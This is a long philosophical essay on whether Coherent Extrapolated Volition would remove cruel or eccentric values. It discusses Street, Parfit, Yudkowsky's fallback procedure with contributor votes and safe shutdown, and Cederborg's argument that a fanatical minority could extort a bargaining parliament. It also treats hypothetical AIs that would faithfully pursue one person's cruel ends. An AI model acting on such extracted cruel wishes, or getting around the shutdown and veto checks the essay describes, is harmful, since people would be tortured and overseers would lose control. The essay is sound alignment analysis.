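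Chappell imagines a man whose psychology is the same all week, but whose preferences are about Tuesdays as such. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as on any other day. Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. He would feel the Tuesday suffering in full, if necessary after being brainwashed into thinking it was Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering on Tuesday.

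Chappell thinks Street has no good answer about what Indy would choose. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and has merely been lucky enough to avoid it. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

This shows that Street made Indy seem sane partly by taking away his suffering, but not what mistake the other man is making. Chappell says this man's indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever, but Street could reply that we are once again imagining ourselves in the machine. One of Chappell's readers, who had accepted the Buddhist version, now agreed that the other man was irrational, but added that the story leaves a lot open and readers fill it in for themselves.

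Whichever of them is right, CEV would treat Chappell's man unpleasantly by leaving him in the machine. He is desperate for it to stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday, and he would presumably stop objecting if he knew the truth. Because his protest depends on a false belief and his indifference doesn't, an AI that set out to correct his errors would act on his indifference.

Other critics are more concerned about Caligula. Hopster quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman, who finds it plausible that in our ordinary thinking Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, even if he wholeheartedly endorses doing so and has no relevant false beliefs. If Street's theory conflicts with how nearly everyone thinks about reasons, that counts against the theory.

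Hopster answers this partly with experiments on how people think about moral disagreement. The experimenters typically gave people a list of statements and asked whether, if two people disagreed about one, at least one of them must be mistaken. Wright and colleagues found in 2013 that the answers varied widely between moral questions. People thought there was an objective answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday in 60 to 85 per cent of cases, but about abortion in the first three months of pregnancy in only 15 per cent. Sarkissian and colleagues had found in 2011 that people were quite sure somebody must be mistaken when both parties came from their own culture, but less sure the more the cultures differed. They were even more relativist about aliens.

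A perfectly consistent torturer may be closer to an alien than to a neighbour, so ordinary opinion might be less firmly against Street than Bratman supposes. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the experiments Hopster describes didn't include Caligula's case. In any case, what people call a mistake has no bearing on whether more thought would change Caligula's mind.

Hopster also suggests that in the most extreme cases, it makes sense not to regard a fully coherent person with very bizarre values as a moral agent. Angra Mainyu similarly compared such creatures to a shark or a crocodile, only smarter. That may describe Caligula well, but it wouldn't keep him out of CEV, which includes people because they are alive and human.

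Angra Mainyu worried that Caligula, or aliens who hunted humans for sport, would plausibly not be morally good, regardless of how anyone felt about it. Combined with Street's theory, this seems to imply that moral truths don't depend on anyone's values, but that some people have no reason to act on them. The commenter wasn't sure whether this was a problem. It suggests that knowing what is morally true wouldn't settle what CEV does, because the AI would work out what Caligula would want, and he could agree that torture is immoral and still want to do it.

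Street also uses Caligula and the grass counter against critics who believe that there are truths about value independent of what anyone values. These critics have to say that we can recognize those truths while Caligula and the grass counter cannot. Street compares this to insisting, without any evidence, that you have won the New York lottery. The comparison depends on how likely our values are to be correct, and her critics needn't accept that every possible set of values is equally likely to be. But even if they are right and Caligula fails to recognize the truth, extrapolation wouldn't correct his values, because he has already learned and thought as much as the procedure can make him.

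### What CEV would do with an eccentric

Suppose an AI extrapolates only the grass counter's volition. If he knew more, he might learn the exact number of blades in every park in the city. But he counts because he enjoys counting, not to find out the number, so he would ignore the answer and start again. If he thought faster, he might find a method that stopped him counting the same blade twice. Making him more the person he wishes he were would change nothing, because he already is that person.

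Growing up together with other people is the only part of the extrapolation that might change him. He might make friends who interest him in chess, though he might just as easily interest them in grass. Even if they did change his interests, they wouldn't be correcting an error.

CEV does have a reason to discount the choice of the Tuesday man whose feelings change at midnight. He agrees to the operation and will then object to it bitterly, which is very close to what Yudkowsky means by muddle. Indy agrees to the same operation and never objects, so his choice involves no muddle. CEV would therefore treat the two men differently, even though they make the same bizarre request.

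The same reasoning explains the warning that ended the online argument about Hitler. Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, the critic's name for the man who wants a universe of stabbing victims, is in effect Caligula with a very powerful AI to serve him. If Snodgrass is content with what he wants, no clause of CEV changes that wish.

The clauses might even make Snodgrass more dangerous. He may now be too disorganised to stab many people, or may hold back because he wrongly believes that a god is watching. The extrapolation corrects both errors and so makes him better at getting what he wants, which is good only if his aims are acceptable.

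The same problem came up in another thread, where a defender of CEV argued that people's true values are the ones they would hold in the limit of infinite knowledge and intelligence. A critic replied that paperclip-making is also self-consistent in that limit, but that this was no reason to include it in CEV. The defender agreed and was willing to call paperclips a "true" value too, but still preferred to maximise true human values.

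This concedes, seemingly without the defender noticing, that a rule about who gets included keeps the paperclips out, and that infinite knowledge and intelligence did nothing to remove them. The rule works well enough against a machine, but it would include a human who wanted paperclips in the same way, and paperclips would count as his true human values.

The defender also said that if someone's mind was incompatible enough with the truth, it would be acceptable to ignore their preferences in the real world and make them happy in a simulation. But this applied to people who refuse to update their beliefs, so it wouldn't exclude the paperclip-maker, who accepts the truth.

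### Whether such people exist

These eccentrics are all invented, and a natural objection is that CEV has to deal only with real people. There are good reasons to think that real people's values are much more alike. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street herself argued that natural selection has deeply influenced what humans value. Humans share most of their evolutionary history, so they have many needs and preferences in common.

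Hopster borrows some of her examples to show that humans differ much less than they might have. A creature could think that killing infants is admirable, that plants matter more than people, or that a purple object is a reason to scream. Nearly all humans agree that a fire is a reason not to put your hand in it, and the agreement is so widespread that we rarely notice it.

The critic who invoked Snodgrass agreed that extrapolated humans would be fairly similar compared with all the minds that could exist, and that most would find something sexy even if they differed a good deal about what. But the critic thought it a mistake to assume much more similarity than that. Hitler had a different upbringing and culture from the people discussing him, and his rise to power suggests an entirely different attitude to power and control. People can easily overlook such differences if they base their picture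 of another person's reflections on their own.

Hopster's account of Laura gives a second reason to doubt that there are many Caligulas. People constantly make choices that conflict with their own values, or overlook facts they would consider important, so hardly anyone is ideally coherent. A man who tortured people for fun would probably be confused, misinformed or in conflict with himself, so reflection would have something to correct.

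This is true of the people CEV starts with, but not of their extrapolated versions. Extrapolation is supposed to make everyone more coherent, so ideal coherence would be normal afterwards, however rare it is now. The only uncertainty is how many of these newly coherent people would want something terrible. For example, a cruel man with a conscience that torments him could become consistent by giving up either his cruelty or his conscience. Perhaps most people would keep the conscience, but that would be because of something else in them, since either choice would make them consistent.

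A more ambitious objection is that a human brain couldn't contain an end like Snodgrass's in complete isolation from other motives. People who enjoy hurting others usually love someone, have been hurt themselves, and want other people to think well of them. If they understood all this clearly, some part of them might always turn against the cruelty. This could be true of nearly everyone, which would make CEV considerably safer. But the definition of extrapolation doesn't imply it, so this claim about how human minds work needs evidence from real people.

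The claim that reflection removes cruel ends would have to hold for nearly everyone before anyone could rely on it for a single person. If one person in a million had a cruel end that survived reflection, about eight thousand people alive today would have one. Everyone else would outvote them if the AI extrapolated all of humanity, but an AI that correctly extrapolated only one of them would pursue his cruel end.

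Most people's deepest values, like the grass counter's, don't rest on beliefs. Exapologist, who finds Street's view attractive, thinks human beings have the basic values they do simply because of how we're made. A mother's love for her son, for example, doesn't depend on a belief about him that she might discover to be false. If CEV removed every end that didn't rest on a belief, it would remove her love for her son as well as the grass counter's desire to count grass.

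## The view that a further standard must remove what reflection leaves

Caligula still wants to torture people after an AI has corrected everything it can correct in him. Removing that wish requires some other justification. The philosopher Derek Parfit found one in the wish itself, because he thought some aims are irrational however well they fit with a person's other desires. People who design procedures for an AI have mostly looked for a rule about whose wishes count, and how much, that would keep Caligula's from having any effect even if nobody can prove him mistaken.

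### Parfit's reasons against certain aims

Hume and Street judge people by their procedural rationality, meaning how well they reason from the beliefs and aims they already have. Parfit also judged the aims themselves, a standard called substantive rationality. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that facts give people reasons to want some things and avoid others, whatever they care about. The fact that an operation will be agonising is a reason to avoid it, and the man who ignores Tuesdays has that reason too. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Parfit thought it objectively true that suffering is bad and that nobody could ever deserve to suffer. If he was right, someone who wants sinners to burn because he thinks they deserve it is mistaken, even if he is right about every other fact.

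Parfit's main argument, which David Sobel (2011) sets out and replies to in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, starts from the premise that everyone has a reason now to avoid being in agony later. On a subjective theory, a person's reasons depend on what he wants, or would want after reflecting with full information. But a man could reflect in this way and still not care about his agony next week. The theory then implies that he has no reason to prevent it. Parfit thought he obviously does have a reason, and concluded that the theory must be false.

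Sobel points out that the objection to subjectivism is stronger when it appeals to agony rather than morality. Many subjectivists accept that a person with no moral concerns may have no reason to be moral, as Street says of Caligula. It is harder to accept that a man has no reason to avoid pain he will find unbearable.

Sobel agrees that we have reasons to avoid agony, but thinks a subjective theory can explain them. Parfit thought that agony is a sensation the person intensely dislikes, that no sensation is bad in itself, and that nobody has a reason to like or dislike a sensation. The reason to avoid agony therefore begins with the person's attitude, roughly as a subjectivist would expect.

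Parfit replied that disliking a sensation isn't the same as wanting it to stop, because you can dislike only a sensation you are having now but can want things for next year. He also thought a subjectivist could count only what the man wants now, or would want now after deliberation, and not how he will feel on Tuesday. Sobel answers that disliking may still be a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since the person knows exactly what the sensation is like. He also thinks Parfit defined subjective theories too narrowly, so that even a successful argument would refute fewer of them than Parfit supposed.

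One of the differences Parfit listed was that likings can make an experience good or bad, while desires can't. Sobel objects that this begs the question, because the two sides are arguing about whether desires can give reasons. (Parfit told him he hadn't meant it as an argument.) A firmer subjectivist than Sobel could make the same complaint about Parfit's whole argument, which starts from the claim that everyone has a reason to avoid agony regardless of what he cares about. Someone who doubts that there are any such reasons can deny that the Tuesday man has one, and Parfit can do little in reply except appeal to the example of the operation again.

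Sobel's own explanation doesn't help with Caligula. It can show that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid the operation if he will hate it when it comes, but the people who will hate the torture are Caligula's victims, not Caligula. To show that Caligula has a reason to stop, Parfit must claim that their suffering counts against his aim whether or not he minds it, and Street rejects that claim.

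Richard Chappell, who criticised Street on future-Tuesday indifference, sides with Parfit here. His *Knowing What Matters* addresses the challenge behind her lottery comparison, that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs were right. His blog post *moral lottery* (2011) considers how we would judge an alien species. If the aliens were kind to other creatures, we could be fairly confident that they were on the right track, whatever process had made them kind. If they enjoyed pointless torture, we would think them abhorrent. Chappell admits that this won't persuade anyone who doubts our judgement, but he thinks we may trust our judgement by default.

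That may be reasonable for a person deciding what to believe, but it is less reassuring as a principle for building an AI, because people with terrible values could also trust their own judgement by default. Even Yudkowsky's imagined al-Qaeda programmers look for advice that would correct mistakes they don't know they are making.

Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing what we ought to do, as a matter of fact, doesn't settle what to do. So even if Parfit was right and we know it, an AI could teach the imagined Caligula Parfit's truths along with everything else, and he might still care about them no more than he cares how many blades of grass are in the park. For Parfit's standard to change the outcome, the AI would have to treat Caligula's indifference as an error and correct it, and somebody would first have to tell the AI which aims are errors.

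### Yudkowsky's refusal to define wisdom

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to do this. When a correspondent complained that CEV turned inalienable rights into something a majority could vote away, he replied that an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it, because it isn't recorded anywhere else. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt a bill of rights, possibly a permanent one. But if he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong.

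He was equally unwilling to have the AI give extra weight to wise and kind people. He thought programmers who wrote their own definitions of wisdom and kindness into the AI, and told it to find leaders who met those definitions, would be taking over the world by proxy. And if the wisest people alive weren't wise enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone.

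He also saw that it is circular to define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser. The AI can instead work out what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, ask that improved version of you the same question, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity, but for Caligula the process begins with whatever Caligula calls wisdom.

Yudkowsky also considered biasing the AI to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He thought this was unnecessary because if someone judges compassion to be better than hatred, CEV would extrapolate that judgement too. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who has reflected on his hatred and likes it.

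Yudkowsky wrote, however, that he would decline to help with certain things even if people coherently wanted them, and that he thought it proper for CEV to decline too. He didn't explain how CEV would determine what to refuse if nobody had specified it. In his view, the programmers may switch the AI off before it is irrevocably in motion, or never build it, but may not steer it towards the results they like.

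### Minds that might not want rescue

An AI that served only a six-month-old baby's extrapolated volition might do something dreadful to the baby, even though the baby has no theory of the world to correct and no wish to hurt anybody. Yudkowsky raised this problem when he explained why the AI shouldn't start by simply giving each person their own wish. Infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most of us would call rescue, even after extrapolation.

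Parents expect a baby to grow into someone who talks, makes friends and argues about politics, but the baby has no such plan. If the AI made the baby vastly more intelligent but added nothing that the baby's own mind didn't call for, the result might be what Yudkowsky called a super-infant, which would never become a human adult. Something similar could happen to a woman with advanced Alzheimer's who wants only to sit by the window. She would probably be glad if the AI restored her memory, but she isn't asking for that. If the AI improved her reasoning without repairing the damage, it might only find her a better window to sit by.

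Yudkowsky suggested that humankind might agree on a range of "satisficing", or good enough, starting states of mind. A mind outside the range would have to grow into it before deciding how to change further, much as a six-year-old might have to become an eighteen-year-old first. He left open whether an adult could then choose to go back to being six.

This standard applies to the mind that has the wish, so it can distinguish between people whose wishes are equally limited. Rawls's grass counter solves hard mathematical problems for a living and would presumably qualify. A man who only stares at a lamp because an injury has destroyed most of his brain might not, in which case the AI would repair the injury before asking whether he wants to stare at lamps. The rule would be humane in many cases, and nobody would have to decide whether counting grass is a sensible way to live.

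But Caligula would qualify too. He is an intelligent adult who remembers his life and understands what he is doing. The range could exclude him only by requiring some minimum of decency, and the people who set that requirement would be judging his values after all. They might also exclude people they merely found odd. For instance, if they considered an interest in other people essential to a healthy mind, the grass counter would have to acquire one before the AI would take his wishes into account.

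Yudkowsky did not propose writing the range into the AI at the start. He thought most people's extrapolated volitions would want infants to grow up human, but he could imagine a thirty-second-century civilisation saying that super-infants should go their own way, and later generations condemning him for letting a majority interfere with infants' free will. He accepted that risk because leaving babies to their own volitions seemed to him like following philosophy off a cliff.

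### The reciprocity test

In the online argument of February 2010, one participant accepted that vengefulness might survive extrapolation. The participant proposed to filter it out by testing whether each person's volition would take into account the volition of a human who would unconditionally take theirs into account.

If a woman would give Caligula's wishes some weight whatever he did to her, and he would give hers none, he fails the standard. Her regard for his wishes must be unconditional because a perfectly selfish man may respect other people's wishes as part of a bargain. But a man gains nothing by respecting the wishes of a woman who will respect his regardless, so if he does it anyway, he presumably cares about her.

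The participant would have applied the test to each way a person's volition might turn out, not to the person as a whole. If Fred's extrapolation usually ended in mercy but occasionally, by chance, in ruthlessness, the AI would drop the ruthless versions and keep the others. Fred would still have a say, but Caligula would not, because his extrapolation ends in ruthlessness every time.

The test was meant to catch perfectly selfish volitions, and also values so fixed that other people's opinions make no difference to them. Its inventor wanted CEV to work and called the test "something of a hack", but conceded that many people's values might really be like this after full reflection, and that only a decision based on values could then rule them out. The test would therefore exclude these volitions because the people who adopt it prefer volitions that reciprocate, not because it finds a mistake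 that extrapolation missed.

The test has a drawback even for people who share the preference. Rawls's man enjoys nothing except counting grass. If that means he cares about nothing else, he would ignore the woman's wishes as completely as Caligula would, and the AI would discard his volition even though he has never harmed anyone. The man with the matchstick cathedral would probably pass, since his plans for the cathedral don't stop him from caring about his neighbours.

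It is also unclear how much weight a volition must give to someone else's to pass the test. If any weight is enough, a torturer could pass by granting his victim a trivial wish, such as choosing the music. If the test requires more, it may remove people we would want to keep. For example, a slaveholder might sincerely give weight to an abolitionist's wishes and ask for the same in return. She would give no weight to his wish to own slaves, so a strict test could remove her. She might still care whether he was ill or hungry, and a sensible reading of the test would let her pass, but someone would have to choose that reading.

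### A fallback for a selfish majority

The test was designed for a nasty minority, or at least for volitions the designers could do without. In the later article on CEV, Yudkowsky returns to his worry that the nasty people might be the majority. This time he supposes that 90 per cent of humanity, after any reasonable extrapolation, would approve of enslaving and hurting artificial people, and would enjoy it so much that even strong objections from the other 10 per cent wouldn't outweigh it.

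In 2004, he thought it dangerous to adjust CEV to prevent this kind of outcome. An adjustment would make the AI more complicated and give the programmers another chance to make an error, and it might rule out something that made more sense than they realised. The later article offers a three-stage procedure that is meant to adjust CEV as little as possible.

The AI first extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they would agree on. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to building it, weighted by their contributions, and lets them vote yes or no on the result, but not amend it. They also have to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, without considering whether refusing might get them something better. If they approve, the AI goes ahead.

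If they refuse, the AI tries what Yudkowsky calls the Fallback-CEV. It starts again with all living humans, but discards the parts of their extrapolated volitions that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. The contributors vote on this result too. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely and its makers reconsider.

The AI also has to prevent people from adapting to the check. If an extrapolated person would worry about the contributors' vote, the AI extrapolates him without that worry. Otherwise, the existence of the vote could keep the first stage from showing what the majority would want if nobody were watching.

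Yudkowsky defends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice contributed nothing to the project and would trample on everyone if she had the power. She demands that the AI count her volition, out of fairness. The contributors can reply that they tried including her and the result was intolerable. Alice thinks it is acceptable for powerful people to act without regard for others, so she has little ground to complain when the contributors disregard her.

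This is a clever answer to Alice, but it depends on her offering a principle. If she says she just wants to win, she can object to losing without being inconsistent. Someone could also object on behalf of the grass counter, who has never demanded anything. If he had unchecked power, he might have every lawn in the world trimmed to a convenient height without asking anyone. That would be enough for the AI to discard his volition, although in real life he only wants to be left alone in the park.

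A strict reading of the reciprocity test would count against the abolitionist, because with unlimited power she would free every slave without consulting the owners. The fallback would still keep her, because she cares about people's welfare.

The contributors are a weaker point. If they are as selfish as everyone else, they will approve of the slavery and the AI will never reach the fallback. If they are merely narrow-minded, they may reject a good future because it disgusts them. Yudkowsky tries to limit the second danger by using their extrapolated volitions rather than their present ones. That helps if extrapolation makes them more broad-minded, but then it is unclear why it didn't do the same for the other 90 per cent.

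### When a few people care very strongly

CEV usually wouldn't need a special filter to stop one person with a monstrous wish, because other people would outweigh him. Under the 2004 paper's rules, wishes count for more when people hold them with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one.

Billions of people who don't want to be stabbed could therefore block Snodgrass's wish without having to prove it irrational. But the same rules would apply to a man who wanted to cover the whole Moon in grass. His wish is harmless, but the AI would also refuse it if other people had plans for the Moon. He might still get a small park there, since few people would care enough to stop him.

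Strength of feeling matters as well as numbers, so that an indifferent majority can't override people who care a great deal. In the later article's example, most people probably wouldn't get much out of hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. Yudkowsky refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament whose delegates have limited influence and can use a large share of it on the one decision that matters most to them.

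This protects people with unpopular moral views, including some who may turn out to be right. But a fanatic also has strong emotions and a settled philosophy. The 2004 rules would make it hard for him to force anything on others, since they make it easier to block an action than to approve one. Before he finished the paper, however, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules would make the AI's initial design too hard to change, and he decided that they might not belong in it. The protection against fanatics therefore depends on how the AI combines people's wishes.

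### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg showed how badly this can go wrong in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He examined the version in which the AI settles disagreements through an imaginary parliament like the one Bostrom proposed in 2009. Bostrom meant it to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but by 2016 the article on CEV had extended it to disagreements between people.

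Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. While they negotiate, they must act as though the AI will pick one vote at random and carry it out, although it won't. This pretence is meant to give even delegates in the majority a reason to compromise, because they might lose the draw. Cederborg notes that without it, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to the rest.

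Cederborg then imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everybody else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. He also assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so a bad extrapolation can't explain the result. The fanatics' wish has survived reflection, and the parliament has to take it into account.

Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise. The other delegates have to take this risk seriously, and they can remove it only by offering the fanatics something. Cederborg supposes that the fanatics would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for a near-certainty of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates would then vote for the lesser punishment themselves.

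In a note added to the later article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave some numbers. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want hell for everyone else. The other 99 per cent value a good future at +1, hell at −100, and a future in which they get nothing but suffer no harm at 0. If the delegates can't agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. For the 99 per cent, the value of that gamble is

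0.99 × (+1) + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Since the alternative is slightly worse than nothing for the 99 per cent, they would let the fanatics have the entire future in return for a promise not to hurt them. In a simple vote, the fanatics, who make up 1 per cent of the population, would have lost by ninety-nine to one.

The result depends on how bad hell is compared with how good the alternative is. If hell is H times as bad as a good future is good, the fanatics can take everything once they make up more than 1 in H + 1 of the population. That threshold is 1 in 101 when H is 100, and about one in a million when H is a million. If H is 100 and only half of 1 per cent are fanatics, which is below the threshold, the gamble would be worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, and the rest would give up about half of what they might have had.

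The fanatics could do more than take everything. Cederborg argues that the lesser punishment could be almost unimaginably bad, provided that the AI could think of something far worse. If the fanatics are still 1 per cent but hell is worth −1,000,000, the gamble is worth about −9,999 to everybody else. Their delegates would do better to accept a guaranteed hell almost a hundred times as bad as the one in Yudkowsky's example. The delegates have to concede more if the AI is better at inventing torments.

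A reader of Cederborg's post suggested that the same problem could arise with five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. The stakes are lower, but the sadist still gets extra influence from wanting something the others dread.

Yudkowsky said that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, ThomasCederborg writes that nobody had noticed it for over a decade. He seems to be counting from Bostrom's original proposal. That proposal had been combined with CEV for about seven years, which is still a long time to miss a flaw that can be shown with one line of arithmetic.

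The objection refutes only one way of combining volitions. A simple majority vote, for example, clearly doesn't give a fanatical minority so much power. But it offers no protection if the fanatics are the majority, which is the problem the parliament was supposed to solve. Anyone who relies on the combining stage to filter out cruel wishes has to specify a rule and check it against both a fanatical minority and a fanatical majority.

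Cederborg proposes another filter. The AI should ignore anyone's preference about Steve unless it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition. Their delegates can therefore no longer threaten him with the worst punishment, so his delegate has no reason to accept the lesser one. Cederborg thinks this changes CEV into something else, because the AI would no longer simply be doing what a group wants. He also acknowledges that a man who hates everybody would see no advantage in the change.

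This filter is more favorable to harmless eccentrics than the reciprocity test or the fallback. The grass counter has no preferences about Steve, so he can keep all his wishes, and the AI can let him count grass in his park. The filter is less favorable to people who want to stop others from doing wrong. The abolitionist wants the slaveholder to lose his slaves, which is a preference about him that he wouldn't approve of and that she doesn't hold for his sake. One could reply that her preference is about the slaves, and that the AI should instead ignore his wish to own them. Cederborg would surely want it to work this way. But then the result depends on how the AI decides whom a preference is about, and people who disagree about slavery may disagree about that too.

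### The view from 1800

Yudkowsky considered having one person check CEV's outcome before it took effect. This Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the future the AI was about to create and answer only yes or no. He thought the AI's safety might require such a check but was uneasy because any good future is likely to contain something that horrifies the people who inspect it.

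He asked his readers to imagine Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. A tolerant, broad-minded judge from 1800 might well have concluded that it had not been.

A person who approved of interracial marriage in 1800 would have seemed depraved or mad to many of his neighbours. If they had been deciding which states of mind were acceptable, or which aims were irrational however coherent, they could easily have excluded him along with Caligula and felt equally sure about both. CEV without such filters gives him a better chance, because the AI would extrapolate his neighbours too, and they might come to agree with him. If they didn't, he would have to hope that he cared about the issue more than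 they did and that the AI weighed strength of feeling as well as numbers.

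## The view that some people have no single extrapolation

Some critics of CEV doubt that everyone has a definite extrapolated volition. There may be several ways for the AI to correct a man's errors, all equally faithful to him, and he may keep an insane wish under some of them and lose it under others. If so, whether CEV filters out his insanity has no answer until somebody chooses between them. People who expect extrapolation to remove the wish and people who expect it to preserve the wish both assume that the procedure has a single result.

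### Loynd's layers of belief

Ricky Loynd gave an early argument for this view in an online discussion of CEV. Loynd (2007) thought the motive for extrapolating people's volitions sounded reasonable, but pointed out that the AI has to distinguish a person's goals from their beliefs, because it must keep the goals while replacing the beliefs with its own, more accurate ones.

This is easy with Fred, who wants a diamond and believes it is in box A. But Loynd argued that most human goals contain further beliefs and expectations. A woman who wants to become a doctor may expect to be good at it, think her patients will be grateful, and believe her late father would have been proud. Her wish to make him proud rests on beliefs about what he was like. Loynd thought that if you kept removing such beliefs, you would eventually reach raw biological drives, which animals have too.

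To show how much would be lost, Loynd asked why we grieve when someone dies. We miss the person's memories, hopes and beliefs, including the mistaken ones, rather than their genetic mixture of drives, which an identical twin might still carry. An AI that replaced all those memories, hopes and beliefs would throw away everything that people value in each other. To avoid this, someone has to specify which beliefs the AI should replace. We can draw that line in toy examples, but Loynd saw no reason to think it exists in general.

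The argument proves less than Loynd wanted, because CEV replaces only false beliefs, and most of the would-be doctor's beliefs may be true. A person can also keep a goal after losing the belief that produced it, as Fred still wishes to be free of hatred after he stops believing in celestial beings. So correcting someone's beliefs needn't reduce them to an animal.

The argument is stronger for convictions that are hard to classify as values or beliefs. A man who thinks his family's honour matters more than his life may regard this as a fact, like his own address. The AI could treat the conviction as a value and keep it, in which case he might die for his family. It could also treat it as a belief that honour exists and correct it, in which case he might not.

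### The author of Time Cube

Someone who had taken part in the 2007 discussion returned to the problem about two and a half years later with a real example. Time Cube was a website on which a man named Gene Ray claimed that four separate days happen at once each time the Earth rotates, and raged at the teachers who denied it. The participant asked what would be left of him without his false beliefs and delusions, and guessed that it wouldn't be much. His values and his identity were probably so entangled with his theory that no principled method could separate them, and no one way of extrapolating him would be the correct one. (The participant was using "delusions" in the everyday sense and had not examined him.)

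Extrapolating Ray could have several results. He might accept that he was wrong about the days but still look for a better neglected truth to teach the world. He might be so embarrassed that he wanted only a quiet life. Or he might keep his contempt for teachers, deciding that they had been right by luck and had never really listened to him. Each of these men could be consistent and well informed, but they want different things, and it's hard to see which of them wants what Ray "really" wanted all along.

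Another participant objected that this was a common-sense prediction about the output of a process that nobody yet has the concepts to specify. The first participant accepted that the prediction should be much less certain. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone confident that Ray would come out sane.

Others thought the problem was real but limited. One participant said that declaring beliefs and desires inseparable was unhelpful, because everyone's can be separated to some degree, and some people's clearly enough to show how to help them. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2007 that CEV was not his most elegant idea, but said it addressed an inelegant problem. A participant who half agreed with Loynd was sure of having some values that didn't depend on beliefs, and was prepared to find that the rest were garbage. This participant said that if some people's minds were too confused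 for anyone to extract values from them, those people were "not salvageable".

This view may be realistic, but it leaves the AI with nothing to act on for the people who most need its help. A kinder suggestion was that the AI might spend most of its time talking through people's confusions with them before proposing any solutions. But how it conducted these conversations might influence what people ended up wanting.

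Another reply was that any precise line between beliefs and desires would be in the AI's procedure for making someone smarter and better, not in the person, where Loynd had looked for it. A participant compared looking for the line inside a person to asking for the yield strength of a car. Yield strength is the stress at which a material starts to bend permanently, and a car has no single yield strength because it is made of many materials. An engineer with a detailed description of the car can still use simple laws to work out what a crash would do to it. Similarly, the AI might apply a simple procedure to a very complicated description of the person.

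Someone else in the discussion described how a procedure like this could work for an agent with a separate part that does all its predicting, by assigning probabilities to what will happen given what it has observed. You could fix that part's output at the truth and leave the rest of the agent unchanged, which would show what the agent wants when it makes no factual mistakes. But nobody has found a separate predicting part in a human being.

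The car comparison is useful, but extrapolation has no equivalent of the crash test that engineers can run when their predictions differ. If two procedures draw the line through Ray's mind differently, the result depends on which one the programmers chose. One participant thought that extrapolation might turn out to resemble medicine, with many separate techniques and no unified theory. But doctors usually know what a healthy patient looks like, whereas what a corrected Ray would look like is in dispute.

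### The order of the arguments

The problem may also affect people whose beliefs are in good order. During Yudkowsky's series of metaethics posts, a commenter named Marcello objected that there was no particular reason to expect extrapolation to be coherent. The arguments a person comes to trust may depend on the order they hear them in, and even on their mood at the time. This is called path dependence because the result depends on the steps taken as well as the starting point.

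For example, suppose Ann is going to hear two arguments, one that any creature's suffering matters as much as anyone else's, and another that only those who can make and keep agreements have rights. If she hears the argument about suffering first and accepts it, she will notice that the other argument implies that babies and dogs have no rights, and reject it as monstrous. If she hears the argument about agreements first, she may find it rigorous and think the other one sentimental. In both cases she has heard the same two arguments and made no factual mistake.

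One reply to Marcello's objection is that a fully informed Ann would know that her values are influenced by the order in which people speak to her. Most people don't like the thought that their values depend on who spoke to them first, so she would keep reflecting until she reached values that didn't depend on it.

This works if the effect is a simple bias. Suppose Ann tends to give too much credit to whoever speaks first. Once she knows this, she can hear the arguments again in the other order, discount her first impression and reach the same view whoever spoke first.

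The reply that each person would find a stable set of values works only if each person has just one such set. Ann could have two, depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. She may learn that the other order would have led her to the opposite conclusion and still find her own convincing. To choose between them, she has to use her present standards, which the first argument helped to form.

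It also fails if she doesn't mind. A man may know that he would love a different town if he had grown up there, and still love his own just as much. He has no reason to go on reflecting until his attachment disappears.

The AI could try every order of the arguments and count how often each result occurs. If Ann ended up caring about animals in 98 per cent of cases, it would be reasonable to call that her volition. If she did so in only half, her extrapolation would have a lot of what Yudkowsky called spread, and the AI should hesitate to act on it. But ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and differences in her mood would add more cases. Somebody must also decide whether all orders count equally or whether those in which a person might actually learn things should count for more. If the result is close, that decision could determine what the AI takes to be Ann's volition.

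Yudkowsky told Marcello that the AI should act only where there is coherence. Another defender accepted that the process would be chaotic but wasn't very worried. The defender imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, living together in comfort for as long as they liked and discussing what the AI should do until a large majority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this might lead to quite different futures, but the defender would be happy with one picked at random. Many different futures can be acceptable even though some, such as one devoted to making paperclips, are not.

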